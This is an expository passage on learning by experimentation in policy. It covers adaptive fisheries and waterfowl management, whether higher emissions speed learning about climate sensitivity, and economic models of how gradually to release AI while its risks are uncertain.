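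The floods have been much less informative about fish. Walters notes that vertebrate populations seldom show their full response in less than a decade or two, and other conditions change in the meantime. There is also only one Grand Canyon, so managers cannot flood one part and leave a similar part alone for comparison. Walters warned that small floods might restore beaches for boaters but do nothing for native fish, while larger ones could harm a popular trout fishery. The sand experiment succeeded partly because a mistake would have been easy to correct and the results came within a season.

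### Mallard hunting rules

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used formal belief updating to set mallard hunting rules since 1995. *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests* (Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky, 2002) explains the method. The agency began with four models and gave each a probability of 25 percent. Each model assumes either that hunting deaths add to natural deaths or that natural deaths fall to compensate, and that breeding declines either slightly or sharply as the population grows.

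Each year, biologists count the ducks and the ponds in their breeding grounds, compare the duck count with each model's prediction, and update each model's probability by Bayes' rule. The agency then chooses among five sets of hunting rules. Hunters take about 13 percent of adult males under the most liberal rules and about 1 percent under a closed season.

| Probability of each model | 1995 | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 |
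|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting deaths add, breeding declines sharply | 25% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Hunting deaths add, breeding declines slightly | 25% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| Natural deaths compensate (two models) | 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The two models with compensation lost almost all their probability in a single year. That was probably too fast, because the calculation left out some of the random variation in survival and breeding. The agency also allows more hunting when ducks and ponds are plentiful, so years with liberal rules differ from other years in duck and pond numbers as well as in rules. The probabilities only rank the four models, and the best of them could still predict badly.

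This is passive adaptive management, since the agency does not choose rules in order to learn from them. Johnson and colleagues calculated that if the agency wanted only the largest long-run harvest and could control hunting exactly, knowing the right model would raise the average yearly harvest from 2.40 to 2.49 million mallards. Under its actual aims, which include protecting the population, and its five sets of rules, the harvest would rise only from 1.62 to 1.64 million. An active policy would have changed the average harvest rate by less than one percentage point.

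These figures gave the agency little reason to experiment, but they cover only the value of choosing among the four models. Johnson and colleagues were increasingly concerned that the more important uncertainty might lie at population sizes and harvest rates the agency had not tried. The figures leave out the value of finding that all four models are wrong under those conditions, and ordinary management is unlikely to reveal such an error.

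The rules have since varied little. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the seasons from 2002 to 2006 were all liberal, and hunters took an average of 11 percent of adult males from the main population. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports that the mallard count in the Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026), which informs the rules for 2027–28, was the lowest in 33 years.

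Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* nevertheless predicts another liberal season, because the agency's models still indicate that current hunting is sustainable. The scientists it cites attribute the changes in duck numbers mainly to water and habitat. They may be right, but many years of similar rules provide little evidence about what stricter ones would do.

The learning in this programme comes from monitoring a hunted population, without any deliberate experiment. It still affects policy, because the updated probabilities inform each year's choice of rules.

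### How often did anyone run an experiment?

Most plans for adaptive management never reach the field. Walters took part in 25 planning exercises for rivers, wetlands and coasts over about 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, only two of which he considered statistically well designed, with adequate controls and replication. In two others, the planners could not find a practical experiment. The remaining 16 either disappeared without a visible product or got stuck in building and refining models.

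Ten years later, in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), Walters estimated that there had been more than 100 attempts. Most had failed in the sense that no experimental programme ever began, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. A few years later, in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, Doremus also found documented successes rare, though she did not make a new count.

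These counts are strong evidence that large management experiments are uncommon, but weaker evidence of why they are uncommon or how well they work. Walters describes the cases he knew, mostly as a participant and always as an advocate. He also counts a plan as a failure if it produced no experiment, although some experiments may not have been worth running. On the Kootenai River in the northwestern United States and Canada, for example, a model alone narrowed the likely causes of a decline in sturgeon. The decline's timing fitted the drop in summer flows after a dam was built, but not the loss of nutrients or backwater habitat. That finding could save managers from spending money on the wrong remedy.

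Published successes probably give too favourable a picture. Abandoned plans often leave no published record, and Walters himself urged supporters to "shamelessly publicize" good examples. The people who design a programme also often report its results, as on the North West Shelf.

Large policy changes are far more common than experiments, but managers can learn surprisingly little from such changes. On the Columbia River, dam operators released extra water in spring to speed young salmon to the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Fish hatcheries, habitat and ocean conditions were changing at the same time, so nobody could isolate the effect of the water. Walters suggested varying the extra water from year to year in a planned sequence, or at least releasing it in only one year of each two-year block. This would have produced a clearer answer and cost less.

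Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, describe a similar problem in the Florida Everglades. In 1985 managers began releasing water in a more natural seasonal pattern, partly to bring back wading birds. They assumed that altered water flows had caused the birds' decline. But some birds might have moved to the Carolinas, and others might have lost feeding grounds at the edge of the marsh, outside the area the new releases affected. If either explanation was right, the birds would not recover and monitoring inside that area would not show why.

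### Why managers refuse

Cost is the most obvious reason to refuse an experiment, but it does not fully explain the refusals. Walters estimated that experimentally cutting the number of hatchery salmon released in British Columbia could cost between $10 million and $100 million a year in lost fishing. Yet the operators on the Columbia spent heavily on a policy that taught them little.

The cost of monitoring is probably a greater obstacle than the cost of the change. Managers pay for surveys over many years, while most of the benefit goes to their successors. Walters notes that management experiments rarely look worthwhile at interest rates of 3 percent or more. At 5 percent, benefits that begin 20 years from now are worth 38 percent of what they would be worth if they began today. Walters argues that society has an ethical duty to invest in knowledge for later generations, as it does in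 parks, but a manager who uses ordinary interest rates may still have sound economic reasons to reject an experiment.

Officials also have personal reasons to delay. Restricting fishing brings immediate complaints, and an experiment may end in embarrassment. An official who waits may see the problem correct itself, or may leave both the problem and the experiment to a successor. This resembles the free riding between oil companies described earlier.

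Agencies may also fear that admitting uncertainty will damage their credibility, and researchers may prefer to study processes in detail. Walters describes seven cases in which planners built a first model, then spent years collecting more data and building more complex models instead of running an experiment. By 2007 he attributed most failures to a lack of resources for monitoring, decision makers' unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme. These explanations are credible, but he did not report how often each one was decisive.

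Agencies sometimes offer a smaller experiment instead. When Walters and Hilborn proposed letting more sockeye spawn throughout the Fraser River, government biologists suggested trying it at only one or a few sites. Walters and Hilborn objected that such a trial could not show whether a larger population would spread into spawning grounds that salmon had abandoned. They had seen pink salmon recolonize the upper river after a landslide early in the twentieth century almost eliminated the species there. A few thousand fish reappeared in one tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning. Walters and Holling later listed the Fraser sockeye among the few fisheries that had adopted an active approach.

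The fear of irreversible loss is strongest when the informative action is also dangerous. Scientists had long argued over whether fishing or the environment caused the Pacific halibut stock to rise and fall. The decisive test would have been to keep fishing hard while the stock declined. Walters cites an analysis of such experiments by Parma and Deriso (1990) and agrees that this one would have been very costly and risky. Refusing it was sensible, because a manager should demand more confidence before trying an experiment that could destroy a stock.

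### Is there a safe baseline?

Walters's main reply to the argument that experiments are too risky is that critics assume the existing policy is safe, when often it is not. A manager should compare the risks of the experiment with the risks of carrying on. In the Everglades, snail kites are abundant in an artificial pool, and restoring natural flows might harm them. But keeping the present flows may harm the wading birds that the restoration is meant to help. An experiment could at least show how large these risks are.

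This is a good argument where the existing policy is already doing damage. It is weaker for halibut, where managers could choose not to fish hard during a decline. It also shows only that the existing policy is risky, so managers still have to estimate whether the experiment is less risky. That will often be difficult, because they consider experiments when they do not know how the system works.

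Walters considers the hardest cases those in which managers cannot undo a treatment, so they lose any unit they treat wrongly. In such cases he recommends finding a reversible action that imitates the irreversible one.

Walters gives the example of the Hudson River in New York, where power plants draw in fish larvae with their cooling water. Environmental groups wanted the operator to build cooling towers, which could cost as much as $1 billion. Walters suggested that the nuclear plants shut down for refuelling at the same time, so that the river would alternate between years of heavier and lighter losses of larvae. Biologists could then see whether fewer losses led to more adult fish. This would cost several million dollars a year, whereas even a 10 percent chance of having to build the towers is an expected cost of $100 million. Walters concedes that there is no objective way to set that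 10 percent.

The North West Shelf had a similar advantage. Sainsbury considered the case unusually favourable because the fish were short-lived and likely to respond quickly, the existing fishery earned little, the foreign fleet could fish elsewhere, and the government could control fishing closely. Even so, he doubted that closures of more than a few years would be justified there. He thought managers would more often find opportunities to learn from ordinary changes to net sizes, quotas and seasons, introduced in a way that allowed comparison.

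### Estimating the value of learning first

Doremus, a law professor, argues that governments adopted adaptive management too readily, often by making it compulsory, without asking whether managers could learn anything useful. She reasons that adaptive management is needed only when information is missing, and improves decisions only if managers can obtain and use that information. She therefore wants agencies to estimate the prospects for learning, and its value, before they adopt the approach. For large or controversial programmes, she wants outside experts to review the estimate and the agency to revisit it periodically.

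Several of these programmes support her case. Sainsbury made such an estimate before the closures, and it showed that an experiment was worthwhile and how long it should last. Analysis also gave good reasons to reject the risky halibut experiment and showed that deliberate experiments with mallard hunting would probably gain little.

The mallard case also shows how unreliable these estimates can be. A 1993 calculation gave a considerably higher value for knowing the right model. Johnson and colleagues think it was probably too high because it compared perfect knowledge with a poorer policy for managers who expected to learn nothing. An agency that relied on the 1993 figure might have paid for experiments it did not need.

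Requiring an estimate can give officials another reason to delay. Most of the planning exercises that Walters describes went no further than modelling, and he thinks further analysis is often wasted on officials who don't want to act. Doremus sets this problem aside by assuming that managers act in good faith, though she doubts that they always do. She also warns that agencies can use adaptive management as an excuse to postpone unpopular limits on economic activity. Her proposals include designating areas for experiments in advance and writing general rules for when managers may conduct them, which would leave less to negotiate each time.

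## Is it worth emitting more to learn faster how the climate responds?

People burn coal, oil and gas for energy, but the resulting carbon dioxide emissions are also in effect an experiment, because the warming that follows shows how strongly the climate responds. Scientists have no second Earth for comparison, so they have to separate this warming from natural variation in temperature. Higher emissions make the warming easier to distinguish, which gives a planner who wants to know how harmful emissions are some reason to emit more.

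The main unknown is the *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually result if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) reports that the likely range of this sensitivity has not narrowed significantly since the 1970s. One reason is that the warming signal emerged only recently. Another is that aerosols, fine particles from pollution, offset an uncertain amount of the warming from carbon dioxide.

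### How much extra emissions reveal

Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, modelled a planner who watches the temperature, revises a belief about the climate by Bayes' rule and chooses emissions again. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, use a simple version of this approach. With their central values, the climate follows

*T* = *f* × (last year's *T*) + 0.966*d* + weather.

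Here *T* is the warming since pre-industrial times, in degrees Celsius, and *d* is the number of times the carbon in the air has doubled. The planner does not know *f*, the fraction of one year's warming that carries over to the next. Random weather has a standard deviation of 0.11°C. If the carbon stays at twice its pre-industrial level, warming settles at 0.966/(1 − *f*). This is the climate sensitivity, and it equals 2.76°C at the central estimate of 0.65 for *f*.

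The planner knows *d* and can subtract its effect, which leaves *f* times last year's warming, plus weather. One year of data therefore estimates *f* with an error of 0.11 divided by last year's warming. The error is 0.11 when the planet has warmed by 1°C and 0.055 when it has warmed by 2°C. Because information is inversely proportional to the square of the error, one year at 2°C gives as much information about *f* as four years at 1°C.

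However, emissions change the warming slowly because each year adds little to the carbon already in the air. Suppose the air holds 781 billion tons of carbon, compared with 590 billion before industrialization, and the planet has warmed by 1°C. Without controls, emissions add about 117 billion tons over ten years. The planner's initial standard deviation for *f* is 0.13, which roughly matches Kelly and Tan's assumption of a one in six chance that the sensitivity is above 4.26°C. The table shows what the planner would know under different plans, ignoring the natural removal of carbon.

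| Emissions | Years observed | Carbon in the air at the end (billion tons) | Standard deviation of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | 10 | 898 | 0.0267 |
| 10% higher | 10 | 910 | 0.0263 |
| 50% higher | 10 | 957 | 0.0249 |
| Uncontrolled | 11 | 910 | 0.0249 |

Raising emissions by 10 percent for a decade provides about 3 percent more information, which the planner could also get by waiting ten more weeks. The planner would have to raise emissions by half to save one year of waiting. Halving emissions would delay learning by only a little more than a year. Learning faster is therefore a poor reason to emit more or to avoid deep cuts.

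The calculation probably overstates how much we would learn from extra emissions. It leaves out the deep ocean, which takes up heat slowly, so the calculated warming reaches almost 0.6°C in ten years. With a slower response, extra carbon would add even less to the signal. Karp and Zhang (2001), in *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, say that a regulator is unlikely to manipulate carbon stocks to learn, but that doing so might make sense for a pollutant that decays rapidly. A regulator could raise the stock of such a pollutant noticeably in a short time and then let it fall again.

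Bauer and colleagues expect stricter air-quality laws, which are separate from climate policy, to reduce aerosols. This would also make the signal clearer by uncovering more of the warming due to carbon. Measures that hide warming could instead slow learning. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021), in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, find that reflecting sunlight would do so under current conditions.

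### How long learning takes

Estimates of how long it would take to learn how the climate responds range from about a decade to thousands of years, mainly because researchers use the models to answer different questions. Kelly and Tan report that Kelly and Kolstad found a planner would need about 90 years to learn the heat capacity of the ocean. Kelly and Tan calculate that a planner would need about 80 years on average to learn the climate sensitivity to within 5 percent.

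Ruling out a very high sensitivity is much quicker. If the first estimate is right, the planner can reject values more than 1.5°C above it within ten years. Averaged over the planner's initial beliefs about the true value, the time needed is about 9 years at 99 percent confidence and 15 years at 99.9 percent. Adding a simple ocean to the model raises these figures to about 16 and 24 years.

Learning is slower if the sensitivity really is high. To distinguish a sensitivity of 2.76°C from one of 4.26°C, the planner has to distinguish an *f* of 0.65 from one of 0.77. Distinguishing 5°C from 6.5°C takes almost eight times as much information, because the values of *f* are closer together, at 0.81 and 0.85. A more sensitive climate provides a stronger signal, but this offsets only part of the difference, and Kelly and Tan find that learning can take 90 years or more when the sensitivity is high.

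Learning also slows when more than one quantity is unknown. The working paper version of *The Climate Change Learning Curve* (Leach 2007) finds that learning may take thousands of years when the planner knows neither how much warming carries over from year to year nor how strongly carbon affects temperature. A strong effect that fades quickly and a weaker one that persists can produce similar warming, so the planner has to tell them apart by small differences in timing. The salmon managers described earlier had a similar problem.

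Bauer and colleagues treat every parameter of a climate model with two ocean layers as uncertain. They simulate observations from 2020 to 2050 under a middle emissions path, assuming a true sensitivity of 3°C. By 2050 the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles is 42 percent narrower than at the start. In the one-equation model above, ten years of observations narrow the corresponding range by almost 90 percent, which suggests that Kelly and Tan's planner learns unrealistically fast.

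Bauer and colleagues find that the *transient climate response* is easier to learn than equilibrium sensitivity. It is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year. Its range narrows by 65 percent by 2050, at a similar rate whether the true value is high or low. The range for equilibrium sensitivity may hardly narrow by 2050 if the true value is high. With a true value of about 5°C, the range is still 2.9°C wide in 2100, because the deep ocean responds over centuries and observations reveal little about it. People can therefore learn how much warming to expect this century well before they learn how much will eventually follow.

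### Does the prospect of learning justify higher emissions now?

A planner might still emit more today because information will arrive anyway. Karp and Zhang (2006), in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages*, study a regulator who is uncertain how much carbon damages the economy. If the damage turns out to be high, the regulator can limit the harm by cutting later emissions, and so worries less about each ton emitted now. They prove that in their model, for a given set of beliefs, the prospect of learning always reduces *abatement*, the cut in emissions below their uncontrolled level.

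The regulator in this model cannot learn faster by emitting more. Damage equals half of an unknown coefficient, times the square of the carbon above its pre-industrial level, times a random shock. Dividing observed damage by the squared term leaves half the coefficient times the shock, however much carbon there is. In the temperature models, by contrast, the weather has the same variance at any level of warming, so a larger signal is easier to detect.

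The 2001 working paper compared regulators who account for their influence on what they learn with regulators who do not, and found almost no difference. But it used the same form of damage function, under which regulators have no such influence, so the result does not show whether emitting to learn would be worthwhile in a model where it was possible.

In the 2006 article, the prospect of learning lowers abatement in the first decade by 16, 19 and 20 percent when the initial estimate of damage from doubling atmospheric carbon is 0.3, 1.33 and 3.6 percent of world output, respectively. These figures look too large. Solving the model with the article's parameters gives reductions of only about 1, 4 and 6 percent, even if the regulator learns the exact damage coefficient after the first decade, which is faster than the article assumes. Slower learning should have a smaller effect still. The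 working paper's result, a fall in abatement from 9.8 percent of emissions to between 9.3 and 9.6 percent, fits this calculation much better.

Current beliefs about damage affect the best policy far more than the incentive to learn does. Raising the damage estimate from 1.33 to 3.6 percent of output increases the best abatement from 9.8 to 23.4 percent of emissions. In the 2001 model, a regulator who starts with the lower estimate when the higher one is true learns slowly, closing 80 percent of the gap between the two in 50 years and 95 percent in 210 years. But carbon also accumulates slowly, so in the 2006 model the stock is very close to the best path within 50 years. In Leach's working paper, too, policy depends on the planner's average estimate and not on the uncertainty around it.

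Kelly and Tan find a larger effect because their planner insures against a small chance of extreme warming. A planner who expects to learn nothing emits 38 percent less at first than one who knows that the climate sensitivity is 2.76°C, while a planner who expects to learn emits only 19 percent less. The carbon tax exceeds its level under certainty by $22.94 a ton without learning and by $8.84 with learning. Learning halves the cut in emissions because the planner expects to rule out the extreme values soon. It would reduce the cut by less if ruling them out took longer, as Bauer and colleagues' results suggest it would.

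Research is another way to learn without emitting more. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) points out that Bayesian climate models leave it out and may therefore give biased results. In *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023), where planners can pay for research, studying the climate affects expected costs about a tenth as much as developing cheaper technology does. It still markedly changes how much they cut emissions, and the best plan includes both kinds of research.

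### Lasting carbon and sunk equipment

In climate policy, both delay and action are hard to reverse. There is reason to cut emissions now because carbon stays in the atmosphere for a long time, but also reason to wait because money spent on equipment to cut them is hard to recover.

Suppose equipment that costs 4 would stop emissions both now and later. Without it, each period's emissions will cause damage of 6 if the climate is sensitive and none if it is not. The two cases are equally likely, and the planner will learn which is true before the later period. A planner who waits and learns that the climate is sensitive will then buy the equipment, but the first period's emissions will still cause damage of 6. The table shows the average costs, and how they would change if the planner could undo either choice.

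| | Build now | Wait for the news |
|---|---|---|
| Neither choice can be undone | 4 | 5 |
| Carbon can be removed at no cost | 4 | 2 |
| Equipment can be resold at full price | 2 | 5 |
| Both can be undone | 2 | 2 |

Sunk equipment adds 2 to the cost of building, and lasting carbon adds 3 to the cost of waiting, so here the planner should build. With more expensive equipment or less harmful emissions, the planner should wait. Learning by acting does not affect this comparison, because the news arrives whether the planner builds or waits.

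Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, argue for acting first, because a planner who controls pollution and later learns that the control was unnecessary can resume polluting, whereas one who fails to control it may not be able to undo the damage. Karp and Zhang, by contrast, expect that the prospect of learning would also reduce investment in equipment that makes later abatement cheaper. They add that research that lets people respond more flexibly to later information might be worth more, but that learning could also make it better to wait and see which technology is appropriate.

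The persistence of carbon in the atmosphere has mattered little in the calculations, because a planner who gets bad news can usually make up for earlier emissions by emitting less later. It constrains the planner only if they would then want emissions below zero, which the models do not allow, as in the example. Karp and Zhang report that Kolstad found this limit irrelevant under reasonable assumptions in a standard climate-economy model, provided that the cost of the equipment is not sunk, and that learning then had a negligible effect on abatement. In a model by Ulph and Ulph, the limit mattered only in extreme cases. But if doubling atmospheric carbon would cost 21 percent of world output, the highest expert estimate that Karp and Zhang use, the best abatement in the first decade is already 78 percent of emissions. Bad news could then easily make the planner want emissions below zero.

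Economists have also looked for policies that avoid a permanent commitment. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023), a planner who learns over time whether the costs of pollution are rising should adopt a policy to cut emissions once confident enough that they are.

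The harm from cutting emissions too slowly at first depends on whether there is time to correct course. Kelly and Tan report that Weitzman doubted there would be, because carbon stocks are difficult to reduce quickly, while Nordhaus thought there would. Their own results support Nordhaus. If the true sensitivity is 5°C, their planner's emissions come within 1 percent of the level a fully informed planner would choose after 14 years, then stay slightly below it for another few decades to make up for the early excess. This result depends on fast learning and on damage that grows smoothly with warming. Karp and Zhang expect that the possibility of an irreversible catastrophe would weaken the case for emitting more while learning, and might reverse it.

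## Should a new technology be released early when only use reveals its risks?

Emitting more carbon is a poor way to learn about the climate because warming responds slowly. Using a new product may reveal its harms much sooner, which strengthens the case for learning by acting. The question became pressing for artificial intelligence in 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that an economy should adopt a transformative technology gradually while learning whether it is dangerous. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) concludes that learning generally favours faster adoption if harms appear only through use, especially if people can later give the technology up.

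### How much use does it take to find a harm?

Suppose a new technology may have a hidden harm. If the harm exists, someone notices it at a rate of 20 percent a year times the share of the economy using the technology. Discovery takes 5 years on average if everyone uses it and 50 years if a tenth of the economy does. In both cases, average total use before discovery equals 5 years of use by everyone. Now suppose instead that the rate is 20 percent a year however many people use the technology, perhaps because laboratories can study it.

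| | Everyone uses it | A tenth use it |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals the harm: average years to discovery | 5 | 50 |
| Use reveals the harm: total use before discovery, in years of full use | 5 | 5 |
| Time reveals the harm: average years to discovery | 5 | 5 |
| Time reveals the harm: total use before discovery, in years of full use | 5 | 0.5 |
| Share using it at discovery, in both cases | 100% | 10% |

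If use reveals the harm and the damage grows with total use, as when each user runs the same risk of injury, a slow release injures as many people as a fast one, but over more years. If use reveals the harm but the damage depends on how many people are using the technology at discovery, because they cannot stop, a slow release reduces the damage by 90 percent. If time reveals the harm, a slow release reduces both kinds of damage by 90 percent.

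Many harms take time to show. Suppose a harm is triggered by five years' worth of economy-wide use, but the warning arrives four years later. A full release then leads to 9 years' worth of use before discovery, while a release to a tenth of the economy leads to 5.4. Slow release therefore prevents some of the damage even though only use reveals it, because fewer people use the technology while the evidence is on its way.

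A planner also has to count the benefits. Suppose full use earns 1 a year, the harm has a 50 percent chance of existing and would cost 3 a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Full use then loses 0.5 a year on average at the start. If people can stop as soon as they discover the harm, releasing to everyone at once is still worth 6 on average, because a safe technology would be worth 20 and a harmful one would lose 8. Releasing to a tenth of the economy for ten years and then to everyone is worth only about 3.7, because it postpones the benefits along with the harm.

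If the harm would come to light over time even without use, the same planner should wait. After about three and a half years without bad news, the probability of harm falls to one third and use stops losing money on average. Waiting until then to release to everyone is worth about 6.7 today. If only use reveals the harm, the planner learns nothing by waiting and should release at once.

Immediate release is no longer worthwhile if users cannot stop using the technology. A harmful technology then loses 2 a year forever, a present value of −40, so releasing it to everyone is worth −10. Starting with a tenth of the economy would be safer, but it would take about 35 years without observed harm to bring the probability of harm down to one third.

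### When time reveals the danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which every sector using it suffers damage. Time is continuous, and a planner tracks the quality of each technology and the probability *μ* that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate *λ*, so each year without a disaster lowers *μ*. When it strikes, each sector using the new technology has probability *η* of being unable to return to the old one.

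Write *Q*O and *Q*N for the quality of the old and new technologies and *g*O and *g*N for their growth rates. *ρ* is the interest rate, *α* is how well the new technology suits the sector, and *δ* is the damage for each unit of the new technology's quality. The sector should switch if

*αQ*N − *Q*O > *μλη* [*Q*O/(*ρ* − *g*O) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*N/(*ρ* − *g*N)].

The planner weighs the extra output from switching now against the yearly chance of a disaster that the sector cannot escape, multiplied by what the sector would then lose. The planner is risk-neutral, and so is cautious only because switching back may be impossible.

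In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A disaster would occur after 20 years on average, half the sectors could not switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally productive, and the old one grows by 2 percent a year. The interest rate is 4 percent. The table gives the dates, in years from the start, calculated from the paper's formulas.

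| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector should switch | 18 | 9 |
| Half of the sectors should have switched | 35 | 48 |
| All sectors should have switched | 43 | 59 |
| All sectors switch if firms decide | 31 | 40 |

A faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier but takes longer to reach the whole economy. The delay arises because damage grows with the technology's quality and faster growth makes the distant future count for more. A permanent loss is worth 71 times the first year's loss at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent. If damage is instead a fixed size, faster growth speeds up adoption (Acemoglu and Lensman, *Online Appendix*, 2024).

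Part of the delay arises because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is no reason to adopt it quickly. If it started out 20 percent more productive and improved by 2.6 percent a year, the first sector should switch after 3 years and the last after about 35.

The technology spreads gradually because the damage it could do differs across sectors. If the damage were the same, all sectors would meet the condition for switching at the same time. Acemoglu and Lensman write that gradual adoption is best because it "enables greater learning", but in their model the speed of learning does not depend on adoption. Gradual adoption only leaves more sectors free to use what the economy learns. In their example with 2.6 percent growth in the technology, no sector uses it for the first 18 years, yet the probability of a disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent over that time.

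In "Regulating Transformative Technologies", Acemoglu and Lensman explicitly assume that learning about a technology's risks does not depend on its adoption. They argue that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, which is plausible if laboratories or other countries supply the evidence. The appendix keeps this assumption in all its extensions, which consider sectors that differ in other ways, smaller or fixed damage, and second-best regulation. In the 2023 working paper of the same name, they acknowledge that in practice early adoption may increase risks or help people learn, and they leave deliberate experiments to later work.

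The condition for switching also gives the largest damage that the benefits could justify. In the slower-growing example, this limit equals the sector's output after 18 years, and rises to 3 times output after 35 years and 5 times after 43. A regulator who cannot estimate the damage can still ask whether it might plausibly exceed the limit. The same question would suit a genetically modified crop that might irreversibly spread its genes to wild plants, since its yield is much easier to measure than that damage.

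### When only use reveals the danger

Gans set out his model in a January 2024 preprint of the same article. In each of two periods, a planner chooses the share *x* of the economy that uses AI. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, causes damage *d*, where *d* is larger than *b*. The planner starts with a probability *μ* that AI is harmful. If it is, the planner finds out before the second period with a probability equal to the first period's *x*, so full use would settle whether AI is harmful, while the planner would learn nothing without any use. Gans compares this with *lab learning*, in which the planner discovers a harm with a fixed probability whatever the level of use.

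Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. Without learning, the planner should release AI if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If the planner can also withdraw it later, a full release is worth

*b* − *μd* + 0.9(1 − *μ*)*b*,

where the last term is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. This is positive for any probability of harm below about 39 percent. At 30 percent, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gains 0.63 from being able to continue a safe technology. The preprint has a sign error in its general formula for this limit, which would put it at 61 percent. The derivation just above the formula gives 39.

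If the planner cannot withdraw AI, the first users must keep it even after bad news. The best first release is then partial over a range of beliefs. With these numbers it is

*x* = 1/2 + (1 − 4*μ*)/(5.4*μ*).

The table gives the best share to release in the first period. In the last two columns, a laboratory would find any harm with probability one half.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Use reveals harm, can withdraw | Use reveals harm, cannot withdraw | Lab learning, can withdraw | Lab learning, cannot withdraw |
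|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0 |
| 27% | 0 | 100% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning through use leads planners who would otherwise hold back to release AI sooner. If AI can be withdrawn, learning does not change the decision of optimists, who would release it to everyone anyway. Gans describes learning as accelerating adoption for optimists too, but only in the sense that it makes each unit of use more valuable.

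When AI cannot be withdrawn, the prospect of learning through use makes a planner at 20 percent act more cautiously and one at 27 percent act more boldly. Attanasi and Montesano found the same pattern for land, for the same reason.

Learning justifies an irreversible release by a pessimist in fewer cases than the preprint claims. Its proposition has planners releasing some AI up to a 33 percent probability of harm, but above about 29 percent such a plan loses money on average, so the planner should release nothing. Just below that limit, the best release covers about 40 percent of the economy, because a very small one would leave a pessimist too worried to continue even if nothing went wrong. In this example, learning justifies the release only if the probability of harm is between 25 and 29 percent.

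Gans also asks how learning interacts with measures that make AI less harmful, such as better cybersecurity or help for displaced workers. If the probability of harm is 30 percent, being able to stop after a full release saves 0.81 on average. Halving the damage to 2 reduces that saving to 0.27 and makes release worthwhile even without learning. Spending to limit harm is therefore partly a substitute for releasing early to find it.

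### Can people give the technology up?

The difference between the two models comes as much from their assumptions about reversal as from those about learning. In Gans's reversible case, damage builds up with use and stops when people stop using the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, damage begins with the disaster and continues only where people cannot stop using the technology. These are the two kinds of damage in the exposure example, and real technologies can cause both.

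Some harmful technologies have been easier to replace than others. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024), Gans notes that governments pushed industry away from leaded petrol and from refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, even though the alternatives then cost more. Petrol cars were much harder to replace. People had known for decades that they polluted more than electric cars, but began switching on a large scale only recently. He also gives the example of light-water nuclear reactors, which companies adopted for civilian power because the US Navy had developed them for submarines. Other designs, some probably safer, fell behind.

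Early use can make a release harder to reverse. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2024) describes regulation as a race between policymakers and an industry that becomes an interest group as it grows. If a government plans to allow release first and restrict later, the industry may by then be better able to resist. Gans's model treats reversibility as fixed, so it leaves out this drawback of a large release.

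These considerations also determine how far economics supports the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing harm. The prospect of better knowledge may justify more restriction today, less restriction or no change.

- If users cannot stop and time reveals the harm, it favours restriction, which is the irreversibility effect again.
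- If users can stop, harm grows in proportion to use, and time reveals it, the prospect of knowledge does not change today's best choice. Each unit of use today does the same expected damage whatever people learn tomorrow.
- If harm rises more than proportionally with accumulated use, it can favour less restriction, as Karp and Zhang found for carbon.

Risk aversion does not determine the answer either, as Epstein's example of the saver showed. A ban can still be right in any of these cases if the expected harm exceeds the benefit. The size of the harm then justifies the ban, without a theory of learning.

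### Firms that bear only part of the harm

Both models describe a planner who counts all the harm, but firms decide when to release products and bear only some of that harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their example that a firm bears the square root of the social damage, so a firm in a sector with damage of 4 counts only 2. Under this assumption, firms finish adopting the technology 12 to 19 years too early.

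Firms may also adopt a technology in the wrong order. AI that produces disinformation might badly damage democracy while earning profits for the social media companies that spread it. These companies would be among the first to adopt it, although a planner would want them to be among the last.

The incentive to investigate can also be too weak. Gans reports that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that firms generally gain less than society does from learning about the harms of AI. Countries can also free ride on one another's experience, as the oil companies did.

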